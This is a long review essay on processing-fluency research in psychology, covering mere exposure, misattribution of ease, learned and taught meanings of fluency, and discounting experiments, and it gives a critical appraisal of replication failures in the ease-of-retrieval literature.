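Angela Lee, a consumer researcher, proposed another way to distinguish the neutral and pleasant views. She reasoned that people can correct an inference once they notice what misled them, but can't easily correct a spontaneous feeling. In a 2001 experiment, she had people count the triangles in abstract patterns that they saw up to six times. They kept preferring the patterns they had seen more often. They also tended to judge that these patterns had more triangles, but that trend broke down at six exposures. Lee concluded that people had corrected their judgment about triangles but not their liking.

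Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, objected that people had counted triangles during the first viewings, so a later question about triangles may have reminded them of those viewings in a way that a question about liking did not.

In Fang and colleagues' first experiment, 219 students read an online article while an advertisement for an unfamiliar camera brand appeared above it 0, 5 or 20 times. Afterwards, the students couldn't pick out the advertisement from a decoy, but those exposed to it identified the brand faster in a noisy image. Positive reactions rose with exposure, from 3.91 to 4.73 to 5.11 on a nine-point scale, while negative reactions hardly changed (3.31, 3.05, 3.39). Identification speed did not statistically account for liking, so the researchers asked about felt ease in the next experiment.

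That experiment tested the two views against each other. Its 304 students heard soft meditation music through headphones as they read, and the advertisement appeared either five times or not at all. Before judging the advertisement, some students were told that the music might make information easier to process and that they should ignore this sense of ease. Others were told that the music might stir up feelings and that they should ignore those. A third group was told only that the music might influence their judgments, and a fourth was told nothing about it.

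Fang and colleagues reasoned that if people infer liking from a neutral sense of ease, only the warning about ease should remove the effect, but if people judge by the pleasure they feel, only the warning about feelings should remove it. The table gives each group's average ratings without exposure and after five exposures.

| What students heard about the music | Liking for the advertisement | Feelings from the advertisement | Felt ease |
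|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 → 5.92 | 3.77 → 4.46 | 3.22 → 3.98 |
| It might influence judgments | 4.76 → 5.77 | 3.52 → 4.39 | 2.63 → 4.11 |
| It might make processing easier | 4.81 → 4.72 | 3.58 → 3.33 | 3.10 → 2.82 |
| It might cause feelings | 4.83 → 4.74 | 4.01 → 3.61 | 4.00 → 3.62 |

Each of the two specific warnings removed the gain in liking, but the general warning did not. Fang and colleagues concluded that a purely cognitive explanation fails, and that ease produces pleasure, which then influences how people interpret the ease.

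The general warning is a good control because it shows that mere caution about the music didn't lower the ratings. But the two specific warnings may have amounted to the same thing. A student with one faint sense of smoothness, whether pleasant or neutral, could recognise it in either description and set it aside, since even a neutral sense might well be called a feeling. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the neutral view than Fang and colleagues take it to be.

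It is also unclear whether the pleasure went away. The students rated how the advertisement made them feel, and a student who credited her pleasant feeling to the music could truthfully give the advertisement a low rating. Felt ease also no longer rose with exposure, even though every exposed group had seen the advertisement five times. This suggests that the ratings measured how much feeling the students credited to the advertisement, which can fall while the feeling stays the same. The instruction to ignore the feeling adds to the doubt, since a student who obeyed it would have given lower ratings on every scale.

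### Pleasure credited to the wrong thing

Schwarz combines hedonic marking with misattribution, holding that ease is pleasant but people can mistake the source of the pleasure. Willems and Van der Linden (2006), in *Mere exposure effect*, worked from a similar combined model and added that a person must also decide whether the cause of the pleasure is relevant. Pleasure she traces to an object's symmetry can still count in the object's favour, but pleasure she traces to a good print probably shouldn't.

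Researchers tested whether expectations affect preference as they affect memory. People saw drawings of unfamiliar three-dimensional objects, then chose between old objects and new ones in pictures whose contrast varied. When the difference in contrast was too small to notice, both contrast and earlier viewing influenced their choices. When it was small but noticeable, earlier viewing had less influence in the clearer pictures, as though people had attributed some of their ease to the picture quality. A very obvious difference in contrast had no effect on their responses. People therefore seem to adjust for causes of ease when stating preferences as well as when trying to remember.

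The neutral and combined views still differ on whether any enjoyment remains after such an adjustment. On the neutral view, the rater with the dough answers no longer enjoys the first one once she attributes its ease to her week's reading. On the combined view, she still enjoys it but no longer takes her enjoyment as a sign that the explanation is good.

Asking a rater which answer she *likes* won't separate these views, because she could be reporting either her pleasure or her judgment of quality. A thirsty hiker who knows that thirst makes the water taste so good still likes the water. He would be mistaken only if he concluded that it was better than other water. Similarly, explaining to a rater where the ease comes from could lower her judgment of quality while barely changing how much she likes the answer.

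A decisive experiment would measure pleasure without asking people about the item. Researchers could show people easy and hard versions of the same content, give half of them a believable outside explanation for the ease, and record activity in the cheek and brow muscles for two seconds after each item. They would collect quality ratings later, then compare easy and hard items on both measures among the people given the explanation.

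| Cheek responds more to easy items? | Easy items rated higher in quality? | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The pleasure remains, and people no longer credit it to the item |
| Yes | Yes | The pleasure remains, and people don't or can't set it aside |
| No | No | The pleasure depended on crediting the item, or the explanation drew attention away from it |
| No | Yes | Ease affects quality judgments by some route other than pleasure |

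The third row is ambiguous because the absence of a smile can reflect where people's attention was. Winkielman and Cacioppo's students who rated their negative reactions didn't smile at easy pictures, even though nobody had explained the ease to them. Researchers could give another group the explanation only after the two seconds had passed, when it could change their judgment but not their first reaction. A further group could do a task with no evaluation, such as saying whether each item mentions an animal. If easy items made that group smile, it would be hard to argue that the smile came from an inference about liking.

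The experiment would have to be large. Winkielman and Cacioppo found an effect on the cheek muscle in a group of eight, but in a 2001 study of repeated photographs by Eddie Harmon-Jones and John Allen, the effect was only 0.15 standard deviations, by Albrecht and Carbon's calculation. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time would take about 360 people who each saw both easy and hard items. Testing whether an explanation reduced the response would take even more.

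## Ease as a cue whose meaning is learned or taught

People can learn within a single laboratory session to treat easy statements as false, and shoppers sometimes want a product more when its advertisement is hard to read. If ease is pleasant in itself, it should raise judgments in both cases unless people correct for it. *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* (Unkelbach and Greifeneder, 2013) proposes an account that covers both positive and negative effects of ease, in which people have to learn what ease usually goes with before they can use it.

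### Judging what nobody can observe

The account builds on the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. In this model, a judge infers a hidden property from observable cues, which may be imperfect. For example, the image on the retina is flat, so people infer distance from cues such as overlap and texture. Overlap is a perfect cue, because an object that hides part of another is always closer. Texture is less reliable, since a surface can look finely grained for reasons other than distance.

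Each cue has a *validity*, which is how closely it goes with the hidden property in the world, and a *weight*, which is how much the judge relies on it. The judge's estimate is a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂ + …

Ideally, the weight given to each cue depends on its validity. If there is only one cue, and both the cue and the property are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best weight is the correlation between them. Suppose ease has a correlation of 0.3 with truth. For a statement two standard deviations easier than average, the best estimate of truth is then 0.6 standard deviations above average. If the correlation were −0.3, the best estimate would be 0.6 below average. Other cues can also make ease redundant. If ease correlates with truth only because reliable authors write clearly, a reader who already knows how reliable the author is should give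 ease no weight.

The learning account fills a gap in the attribution account, which had no settled way to determine how much ease counts or in which direction. It also gives "bias" a stricter meaning, because relying on ease is a mistake only when the weight people give it doesn't match how well it predicts what they are judging, as when investors favour companies whose names are easy to pronounce.

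### Experience, attribution and interpretation

Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe three steps between the mental process and the judgment. A person first has to *experience* the ease. They compare this to hunger, which people feel without knowing their blood sugar level, and mostly only when that level departs from normal. Dechêne and colleagues showed in 2009 that the effects of ease also depend on contrast. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, and liked repeated Japanese characters more than new ones, only when the list mixed old and new items.

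She then has to *attribute* the ease to something relevant, such as reading this sentence, and not to background music or a good night's sleep. As Greifeneder also argued in work with Bless and Scholl, people usually get this right.

Finally, she has to *interpret* the ease. Suppose she quickly thinks of a dozen words beginning with "r" and correctly attributes the ease to recalling those words. The ease could mean that such words are common in English, that she has a large vocabulary, or that she read a list of them this morning.

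Psychologists often merge the last two steps, attribution and interpretation, by saying that people "attribute ease to truth". Separating them matters because a person can know exactly where a feeling came from and still not know what it means. A tenant who realises that ninety-word sentences make her lease hard to read has attributed the difficulty, but she might still conclude either that a careful lawyer wrote the lease or that the landlord has something to hide. Attribution determines whether the difficulty affects her judgment of the lease, and interpretation determines in which direction.

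A model this flexible could explain almost any result, so Unkelbach and Greifeneder list findings that would count against it. One would be ease affecting two judgments at once, because the model assumes that a person settles on a single attribution and interpretation. A statement that is easy to process should not seem both truer and more likeable. Consistent with this, people in Weisbuch and Mackie's experiment who had already rated the photograph's clarity no longer found the essay more convincing. Schwarz, however, expects that people will often find the same easy thing both beautiful and true.

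### Feedback that easy statements are false

Without training, people treat easy-to-read print as a mild sign of truth. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when they appeared in highly visible colours, such as blue and red, than in fainter ones, such as yellow.

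Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, used feedback to try to reverse people's tendency to judge easy-to-read statements as true. Participants judged obvious statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and were told after each answer whether they were right. The false statements always appeared in high contrast and the true ones in low contrast. Participants then judged, without feedback, statements that few people could be sure about, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah". They called the hard-to-read, low-contrast statements true more often.

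Participants might have learned a rule about colour, such as "pale means true", without using any feeling of ease. The size of the effects makes this more plausible. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put the effects of contrast in this experiment at 1.09 to 1.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 in Reber and Schwarz's.

Unkelbach therefore ran another experiment that removed the colours after training. Participants first read a set of statements, then went through the feedback training with pale and dark print. In the final test, every statement was black on white, but half were statements they had read at the start. People who had learned that dark print meant "true" showed the usual effect and believed the repeated statements more. People who had learned that pale print meant "true" believed the new statements more.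 Since a rule about colour could not separate repeated from new statements when all were black, Unkelbach and Greifeneder conclude that people had learned something about the ease itself, and that contrast and repetition produce the same feeling.

### A lesson that did not transfer

Silva and colleagues doubted that ease from repetition and ease from print contrast are interchangeable. They argued that a lifetime of experience connects repetition with truth, whereas print contrast has no such connection and may affect judgments of truth only because easy print makes a statement feel familiar. If so, the meaning of repetition should be harder to reverse in a short training session than the meaning of print contrast.

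In one experiment, 45 students were trained to associate ease with falseness, some through repetition and others through contrast. Afterwards, students trained with contrast called about 51 percent of the pale statements true and 46 percent of the dark ones, a small reversal of the usual effect. Students trained with repetition still showed the usual effect, calling about 62 percent of the repeated statements true and 54 percent of the new ones.

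The repetition group may have had little ease to learn from. During training, they answered repeated statements no faster than new ones. Silva and colleagues think that resisting the habit of believing repeated statements slowed them down. But all the repeated statements in this phase were false, and people generally take longer to judge false statements, which could also have hidden a gain in speed from repetition.

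Their second experiment was closer to Unkelbach's transfer test. They used contrast to train 47 students, teaching some that easy-to-read print meant "true" and others that it meant "false". In the test, they varied contrast and repetition together. The table shows the approximate share of statements each group called true.

| What training taught | Repeated, dark print | Repeated, pale print | New, dark print | New, pale print |
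|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy print means "true" | 63% | 56% | 54% | 49% |
| Easy print means "false" | 70% | 78% | 55% | 60% |

The training reversed the effect of contrast, so the second group believed pale statements more than dark ones. It did not reverse the effect of repetition, which raised belief about twice as much in the second group as in the first, the opposite of what would happen if the training had transferred to repetition.

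Silva and colleagues suggest that people confuse the two sources when only one varies, as in Unkelbach's test, but can tell them apart when both vary. The students would not have needed to notice two different feelings, because they could see which letters were pale. This makes the colour-rule explanation attractive again, although it still can't explain why Unkelbach's participants applied what they had learned to black print. Silva and colleagues did not run Unkelbach's version of the test alongside their own, so differences in the statements or the students could also explain the disagreement.

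Evidence from memory judgments also goes against transfer. In 2012, Justin Olds and Deanne Westerman taught people that ease meant a word was new. Unkelbach and Greifeneder cite this work as a replication, and the reversal did work for the kind of ease that people had trained on. But according to Silva and colleagues, it did not carry over from contrast to repetition, or from judging whether a word was old to judging how often it had appeared. Unkelbach and Greifeneder's model, in which people learn the meaning of ease separately for each kind of judgment, predicts the failure to carry over to a new question, but the failure to carry over to a new source of ease counts against it.

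### Telling people what ease means

Learning from feedback is slow, and people may not be able to say what they have learned. A researcher can instead tell them what ease means. In a 2001 study, Winkielman and Schwarz asked people to recall either four events from their childhood, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. They told some participants that happy memories fade quickly and others that unhappy memories do. Then they asked everyone how pleasant their childhood had been.

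Someone who struggles to recall twelve childhood events has reason to think her childhood was happy if she believes that happy memories fade, and unhappy if she believes that unhappy memories fade. Participants' ratings followed this logic. They drew opposite conclusions from the same difficulty, and could hardly have been wrong about its source, since they knew they were struggling to remember.

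Briñol, Petty and Tormala found a similar pattern in 2006, when they asked people to think of arguments for a new examination policy. People who learned that ease was a good sign favoured the policy more when the arguments came easily, and people who learned that it was a bad sign favoured it more when the arguments were hard to think of.

Teaching people what ease means does not always change their judgments, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, note that Winkielman and Schwarz's reversal was reliable only among people who had recalled twelve events, the harder task, and that beliefs made no significant difference among those who had recalled four. The instructions may have changed what difficulty meant more than what ease meant.

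Wang and colleagues showed students Chinese words in very large or very small type and asked how likely they were to remember each one. People tend to expect to remember large words better, although size made no difference to recall in this research. The researchers told some students that ease helps memory and others that it harms memory, then analysed the 25 in each group who still believed what they had been told after the task. Those who believed that ease helps gave large words a 57 percent chance of being remembered and small ones 47 percent. Those who believed that ease harms memory gave both about 56 percent, so the taught belief removed the usual effect but did not reverse it.

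In another experiment, the researchers told students that neither ease nor type size affects memory. The 37 who accepted this still rated large words slightly more likely to be remembered (48 against 44 percent). Wang and colleagues conclude that people use ease both through their explicit beliefs and through an automatic habit, and that the two cancelled out in students who believed that ease harms memory. They argue that people have connected ease with remembering many times, but have never had occasion to connect ease of recall with a happy childhood. Silva and colleagues make much the same point about repetition and truth. A short lesson seems able to give ease a meaning when people have no strong habit of interpreting it, and to weaken such a habit when they have one.

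The habit is harder to interpret if ease is pleasant. Unkelbach and Greifeneder say their model works whether ease starts out pleasant or neutral, but that if it is pleasant, people should learn more easily that ease goes with good things than with bad ones. The missing reversals in both studies fit that prediction as well as they fit an explanation based on a lifetime of practice.

People appear to apply a taught meaning of ease beyond the statements used to teach it. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (2009), Unkelbach and Stahl used a statistical model that estimates how often different mental processes produce an answer. They concluded that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret this ease. In their second experiment, people read statements and then learned that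 all of them were false. Later, they tended to reject both those statements and new ones that were easy to process because they were true.

Unkelbach and Greifeneder interpreted this as people applying the new meaning, "easy means false", to ease from a different source. But easy statements also seem familiar, as in Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard's experiments with masked words. Participants may have thought they had read these new statements earlier and rejected them for that reason, without giving ease a new meaning.

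### When difficulty makes a product seem special

People can also come to a task with their own ideas about what ease means, and Schwarz argues that once the task has brought one suitable lay theory to mind, they stop looking for others. In *When Products Feel Special*, Pocheptsova, Labroo and Dhar use shopping as an example. People want everyday goods to be familiar, so ease is a good sign, but they want goods for special occasions to be rare, so ease may suggest that something is too common.

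In one study, 119 students read an advertisement for a cheese and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to buy it. The advertisement described either an everyday cheese for grilled sandwiches or a gourmet one for special occasions, and it used either a plain font or a grey embossed font that was hard to read. The hard-to-read font lowered the rating of the everyday cheese from 5.45 to 4.24 but raised that of the gourmet cheese from 2.78 to 4.21.

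Embossed grey lettering may look more luxurious, which would suit gourmet cheese however hard it was to read. The second study avoided this problem by asking 135 students to think of either one or five occasions for visiting a restaurant. Students who had to think of five recommended a fancy French restaurant more strongly than those who thought of one (6.78 against 6.03), but the number made no reliable difference for a casual Thai restaurant. But five occasions are also five reasons to go, so this result could come from the content of the students' thoughts rather than from the difficulty of thinking of them.

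The researchers then kept the product the same and varied the ideas people had in mind. Sixty-seven students searched a puzzle for hidden words, either everyday ones such as "common" and "daily" or special ones such as "rare" and "exclusive", and then read an ambiguous advertisement for cheese. After the everyday words, students rated the cheese higher when the font was easy to read (4.79 against 3.38). After the special words, they rated it higher when the font was hard to read (4.80 against 4.05), but this difference reached only p < .06 even in a one-tailed test.

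The fourth study separated attribution from interpretation. Students read an advertisement for chocolate truffles in an easy-to-read font, in a hard-to-read font, or in the hard-to-read font after a warning that it might make the text difficult to read. At the end of the session, the researchers asked whether truffles are for special occasions. These are the students' average ratings of how likely they were to buy the truffles.

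| What the student believes | Easy font | Hard font | Hard font with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truffles are for special occasions | 4.08 | 5.90 | 4.15 |
| Truffles are not for special occasions | 4.31 | 4.20 | 4.45 |

Difficulty raised ratings only among students whose beliefs made it a good sign, and only when they had not learned that the font caused it. The study measured these beliefs after the ratings rather than assigning them, so students who had rated the truffles highly might have become readier to call them special. The priming study assigned the idea in advance, which makes that explanation less likely overall.

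### One reversal, two causes

Ease can lower a judgment in two ways. A person may have learned that ease is a bad sign, or she may have overcorrected by crediting too much of it to another cause. Under the formula from the attribution account, both can produce the same result. The answer that deserved 4 points on its content felt 2 points easier than the judge expected. If w, the weight she gives to ease, is 0.5 and she credits 3 points of ease to something else, her judgment falls to 3.5. It also falls to 3.5 if she credits no ease to anything else but has learned that ease is a bad sign, so that w is −0.25.

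To tell the two apart, an experimenter could convince her that only the answer caused the ease. Her judgment would then rise to 5 if she had been overcorrecting, but stay at 3.5 if she took ease as a bad sign.

The truffle study, a similar test with difficulty, suggests that students rated the truffles higher in the hard font because they took the difficulty as a good sign about the truffles. A warning about the font brought the ratings back down to the level of the easy font. If the ratings had been higher because students noticed the hard font and made too much allowance for it, the warning should have kept them high.

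Many published reversals lack a test like this, so researchers can classify the same result differently. For example, Daniel Oppenheimer found that people judge famous surnames to be rarer. Unkelbach and Greifeneder treat this finding as interpretation, while Wang and colleagues treat it as discounting.

### When ease is a good cue

Silva and colleagues collect several reasons to disagree with Ian Begg and colleagues, who wrote in 1992 that there was "no logical reason for repetition to affect rated truth". People mostly try to say what they believe, so true claims tend to circulate more than false ones. A fact also has one true version and many possible false ones.

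The second reason can hold even when most people are wrong. Suppose sixty people tell someone the year a bridge opened. Twenty-four give the right year, and the other 36 are spread evenly over twelve wrong years. She hears the right year 24 times and each wrong year three times, so the right year feels most familiar. Familiarity fails as a cue when errors converge on one popular myth, or when one source keeps repeating the same falsehood.

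Ease can also go with truth even without repetition. Schwarz notes that people find material easier to process when it is coherent and agrees with what they already believe. Difficulty can therefore alert a reader to a contradiction in an argument. But this kind of ease is only as good a guide to truth as the beliefs it depends on, and someone with false beliefs will find many false statements easy to process.

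Experiments on these effects can't show how useful ease is in daily life, because researchers break the connection between ease and truth by repeating as many false statements as true ones and choosing print colours at random. The experiments do show that people keep using a cue after it has stopped being valid. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) argue that people use ease because they have learned that it goes with truth in their environment, and people can correct the weight they give it only if they find out when it has misled them. A juror who believes a smooth witness might learn from later evidence that the witness lied, but most jurors never hear whether they were right.

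The value of ease as a cue also depends on the question. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ease was a poor guide to memory because students remembered large and small words equally well. It is a much better guide to clarity, since a clear explanation is one that readers find easy to follow. A rater who finds the first dough answer easy to read has good evidence that it is clear, at least to people who have read the same sorts of things as she has, but weaker evidence that resting relaxes gluten.

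## What happens when difficulty is given another explanation

Discounting accounts predict that a tenant who blames a dim lamp for her trouble reading a lease will stop holding that trouble against the landlord. In most experiments on discounting, researchers make something hard, offer people an outside cause for the difficulty, and check whether their judgment recovers. The best-known of these experiments concerned memories, and later summaries often get its details wrong.

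### Twelve examples of being assertive

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked 40 female students to describe six or twelve occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Most people in pretests could easily think of eight or nine occasions but struggled to get past ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness from 1 to 10. Those who had described six assertive occasions averaged 6.3, and those who had described twelve averaged 5.2. Students who had described unassertive occasions showed the reverse, averaging 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. The pattern fell just short of significance (p = .071).

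The effect doesn't come from students padding the twelve-example lists with weak examples. In a second experiment, with 158 students, two judges rated the last two examples on a sample of the lists and found that those on the longer lists were, if anything, more extreme.

The second experiment also included a first attempt at discounting. The researchers told some students that most earlier participants had found the task easy, and others that most had found it difficult. A student who struggles and hears that most others did too has a reason to blame the task. The effect of list length was weaker among students whose experience matched what they had heard about others, but not significantly so. Schwarz and colleagues suggested afterwards that people judge their assertiveness by their own feelings and don't much care how others found the task.

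### What the researchers said about the music

In the third experiment, 78 women described their six or twelve occasions while listening to meditation music through headphones. According to the original report, the researchers told some students that the music helped people recall times when they had been assertive and at ease, and told others that it helped people recall times when they had been unassertive and insecure. Greifeneder and Schwarz (2013), in *Metacognitive processes and subjective experiences*, later called the music "allegedly distracting", which differs from the original report even though Schwarz had led that study.

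The first story gave students recalling assertive occasions an outside cause for any ease. The second only hinted at a cause for difficulty, because students had to infer that music that brings back insecure moments might interfere with recalling assertive ones. The table groups the average assertiveness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, by what students were told about the music.

| What the students described | Told that the music brings back assertive moments | Told that the music brings back insecure moments |
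|---|---|---|
| Six assertive occasions | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Twelve assertive occasions | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Six unassertive occasions | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve unassertive occasions | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The top row fits both discounting and augmentation. Students who could credit the music for their six assertive memories rated themselves 3.9, while students told that the music favoured unassertive memories rated themselves 5.6. Without a group that was told nothing about the music, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the first group discounting its ease and how much from the second giving its ease extra weight.

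The first group may also have overcorrected. After describing six assertive acts, these students rated themselves less assertive (3.9) than students who had described six unassertive acts and could credit the music for those (5.1). The difference reached only p < .06 in a one-tailed test.

The result is weaker for difficulty than for ease. Among students who described twelve assertive occasions, those who could blame the music for their difficulty rated their assertiveness 4.8, and those who had struggled despite the music's supposed help rated it 4.5. Among those who described twelve unassertive occasions, the gap was 0.4. Both gaps are in the predicted direction, but each group had only nine or ten students, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 0.7. Among students who described six occasions, which was easier, the gaps were 1.7 and 2.0. The experiment therefore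 mainly shows that people adjust for ease, although psychologists often cite it as showing that people excuse difficulty.

The arrangement of the table also shows an ambiguity in the main statistical result. Schwarz and colleagues reported a significant three-way interaction between the kind of memory, the number of memories and whether the music could explain the student's experience. This interaction is arithmetically the same as the difference between the two column averages, 3.9 and 5.0. The attribution account predicts a lower number in the first column in every row, but any other process by which the story about the music lowers self-ratings would produce the same pattern. A student might think, "The music is putting these assertive moments in my head, so they aren't much evidence of what I'm like." She would then be correcting for the content of her memories, without having noticed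 any ease.

The effect was concentrated among students with six examples, which favours the ease account because they should have had more ease to explain. But it isn't clear that they found the task easier. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 9 (difficult), they rated it 5.9 and students with twelve examples rated it 6.7, a difference that was not significant.

### Faint toner and an awkward font

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) gave 27 Stanford students an excerpt from a personal statement by an applicant for graduate study in English. Some received a normal copy, while others received a pale, streaked one printed when the department's printer was low on toner. Nobody mentioned the toner, but Oppenheimer assumed that anyone who had seen such a page before would know why it was hard to read.

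The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in that decision. Oppenheimer combined the two into a score from −7 to 7. The students also rated the applicant's intelligence from 1 to 7. The applicant scored higher on both measures when the copy was faint, with 2.0 against −1.8 for admission and 5.0 against 4.0 for intelligence.

This looks like overcorrection. Suppose, in the formula from the attribution account, that the essay deserves 4 points and reads 2 points harder than expected, and that w is 0.5. A reader who blames the author for the difficulty gives the essay 3. If she blames the toner for those 2 points, she gives it 4, as she would have on a clean page. If she blames the toner for 4 points of difficulty when it caused only 2, she gives it 5.

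Oppenheimer's preceding experiment weakens this explanation. He gave 51 students another essay in either Times New Roman or italic Juice ITC, a hard-to-read decorative font. He printed the instructions and rating scales in the same font as the essay so that students would think the experimenter had chosen it, and the five students he interviewed afterwards did think so. The difficulty therefore had a cause unrelated to the author, and if those five were typical, the students knew about it. Yet students who read the hard font rated the author as less intelligent (4.04 against 4.50). The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about p = .10.

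A reader may know who chose a font without realizing that the font is making the text hard to read. Streaks are an obvious fault, but an odd font can pass as a matter of taste. Oppenheimer adds that the cause has to be more obvious when people are short of time and can be less obvious when they are motivated to think carefully. This is reasonable, but unless researchers measure beforehand how obvious a cause is, they can make the attribution account fit either result by concluding that the cause was obvious enough if ratings recover and not obvious enough if they don't.

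The toner experiment also did not measure whether the students blamed the toner, or even whether they found the page hard to read. They may instead have read the faint copy more slowly and found more in it. The sample was so small that a difference had to be about 0.8 standard deviations to reach significance, so any significant result would have looked large. Oppenheimer's differences were 0.86 and 1.09 standard deviations. He took the toner method from a separate project of his on how people sort things into categories, where faint print also reversed the usual effect. This gives the reversal some support, although it comes from the same researcher.

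### Shoppers and examiners

Difficulty can also make people put off a decision. In *Preference Fluency in Choice* (2007), Novemsky, Dhar, Schwarz and Simonson made choices feel harder without changing the options. In the first of four studies, they printed the descriptions in a hard-to-read font. In the other three, they asked people to think of many reasons for their choice instead of a few. People who found the choice harder were more likely to defer it in the first two studies. In the last two, they more often picked a compromise, such as a mid-priced camera with middling features.

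The effects of difficulty disappeared when researchers led people to attribute it to something unrelated. According to Greifeneder and Schwarz, people only had to realise that the font might be the cause. Their choices then returned to normal without reversing, as did the ratings of Pocheptsova and colleagues' truffle buyers after a warning about the font. People can therefore overcorrect when they have another explanation, but this doesn't seem to be the usual outcome when researchers point out the cause themselves.

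Handwriting studies are closer to the work of rating text. In *On Writing Legibly* (2010; abstract reprinted in the blog post *Was mom right?*), Greifeneder and colleagues reported three experiments in which people evaluated essays more positively when the handwriting was more legible. They linked the bias to how easily readers could process the writing, and added that it "is not inevitable but can be controlled for". That claim is weaker than discounting, because a grader can set handwriting aside when told to without working out why one essay felt better than another. *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues, 2012) again treated the bias as systematic and also examined inferences about the writer's gender.

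Some graders may not want to set aside the difficulty that bad handwriting causes. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print*, 53 teachers marked compositions that impartial experts had given 80 percent. The compositions varied in legibility, writing tools, and decoration such as colour and underlining. The teachers let these features affect the grade only when they considered them relevant and fair. A teacher can know that bad handwriting caused her difficulty and still deduct marks because she thinks writing legibly is part of the assignment. In Willems and Van der Linden's terms, she has judged the cause to be relevant.

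### How much of the effect felt ease carries

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 582 results from 263 studies in which people had to think of a few or many examples. When people then judged the thing they had been recalling, the average correlation between being asked for fewer examples and giving the judgment that ease would suggest was .25. The correlation was −.18 in conditions that the original researchers had designed to weaken or reverse the effect. Giving people another cause for the difficulty, such as music or an oddly shaped writing space, clearly reduced the effect and could reverse it.

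Whether felt ease produces these results is a separate matter, since a longer list differs from a shorter one in other ways. Weingarten and Hutchinson used *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into the part that goes through a measured step and the part that does not:

total effect = (a × b) + c′

Here a is the effect of list length on how easy people say the task was, and b is the link between that reported ease and the judgment among people with the same list length. c′ is the effect of list length on the judgment that doesn't go through reported ease.

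| Type of condition | Through reported ease (a × b) | By other routes (c′) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | .114 | .105 |
| Designed to weaken or reverse the effect | .042 | −.205 |

In the standard conditions, reported ease accounted for about half of the effect. The other half can't come from people relying on the number of examples, because a longer list would then push their judgment in the opposite direction. Weingarten and Hutchinson consider several possibilities, including that people who struggle to think of examples spontaneously think of counterexamples.

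If the attribution account is right, a rival explanation should weaken the part of the effect that works through felt ease. That part did shrink, by .072, but the part that works through other routes changed by .310, more than four times as much. These averages cover moderators such as mood and expertise as well as rival explanations, but Weingarten and Hutchinson conclude that such manipulations work mainly by introducing influences that oppose ease.

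A student who no longer trusts her sense of difficulty is probably influenced by the list itself, since she can still judge her assertiveness by the twelve examples she recalled. Schwarz and colleagues expected this in 1991, so it isn't a problem for discounting. But it makes a reversal in a recall experiment poor evidence of overcorrection, because people who ignore the feeling and count their examples will also show a reversal. The toner experiment avoids this problem because both groups read the same words.

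The split between the two routes is also uncertain. People who think of themselves as assertive may say that any task was easy, which would inflate the apparent role of ease. Imprecise questions about ease would make that role look smaller. When Weingarten and Hutchinson adjusted for plausible amounts of both problems, the share attributed to ease fell.

### Trouble repeating the recall effect

A literature overstates its effects when successful studies are more likely to be published. Weingarten and Hutchinson found signs of this bias and estimated that it accounts for up to a third of the standard effect. Their corrected correlations were .16 by one method and .19 by the one they preferred.

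The Replication Index blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) gives a much lower estimate. It argues that seven data points with fewer than ten participants each had distorted the meta-analysis's correction. Six came from a single dissertation on children, which the meta-analysis had split up. When the analysis gave larger samples more weight, the corrected effect was about zero (.006). In a new set of 128 published tests, 83 percent were significant, but the model estimated that only 8 percent of all tests ever run would be.

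Such corrections assume that larger effects in small studies are a sign of bias, and the method behind the near-zero estimate tends to understate real effects. Large replications of the original experiment are more informative, and two of them failed. As Replication Index recounts, Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated twelve well-known experiments with national samples, and only the assertiveness study, with 1,323 participants, did not replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, tested 661 people and found no evidence that list length changed their ratings of assertiveness. Yahalom and Schul (2016) did find the effect, but in a group of 20. They also concluded that neither distraction nor misattribution could explain their results, and stressed how people perceive the background to the task.

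Both large replications tested the basic effect, which has to exist before another explanation can remove it. If struggling to recall examples doesn't make people feel less assertive, the 1991 music result either arose by chance or occurred because the stories about the music changed self-ratings in some other way. Other evidence in this area also needs care, because Lawrence Sanna and colleagues conducted five of the studies that Replication Index found statistically strongest, and Sanna retracted eight articles, including one on ease of recall, under suspicion of fraud.

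The failure may be specific to assertiveness, though. Most adults have a settled idea of how assertive they are, and a few minutes of list-making may not change it. Replication Index finds more credible evidence where people have less information to judge from, such as how expensive a shop is or how well they remember a particular New Year's Eve. A rater seeing an answer for the first time also has no settled opinion of it, so the failed replications are a weaker objection to effects of ease on ratings of text than to the original study.

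### Excusing difficulty and marking down ease

The students with the faint copies had a reason to be generous, because the toner wasn't the applicant's fault and allowing for it meant thinking better of the applicant. A rater who discounts a model's house style has to think worse of an answer she enjoyed reading, even though there is nothing wrong with it. She is also less likely to ask why the answer was easy to read, because nothing interrupts her reading the way streaks on a page do.

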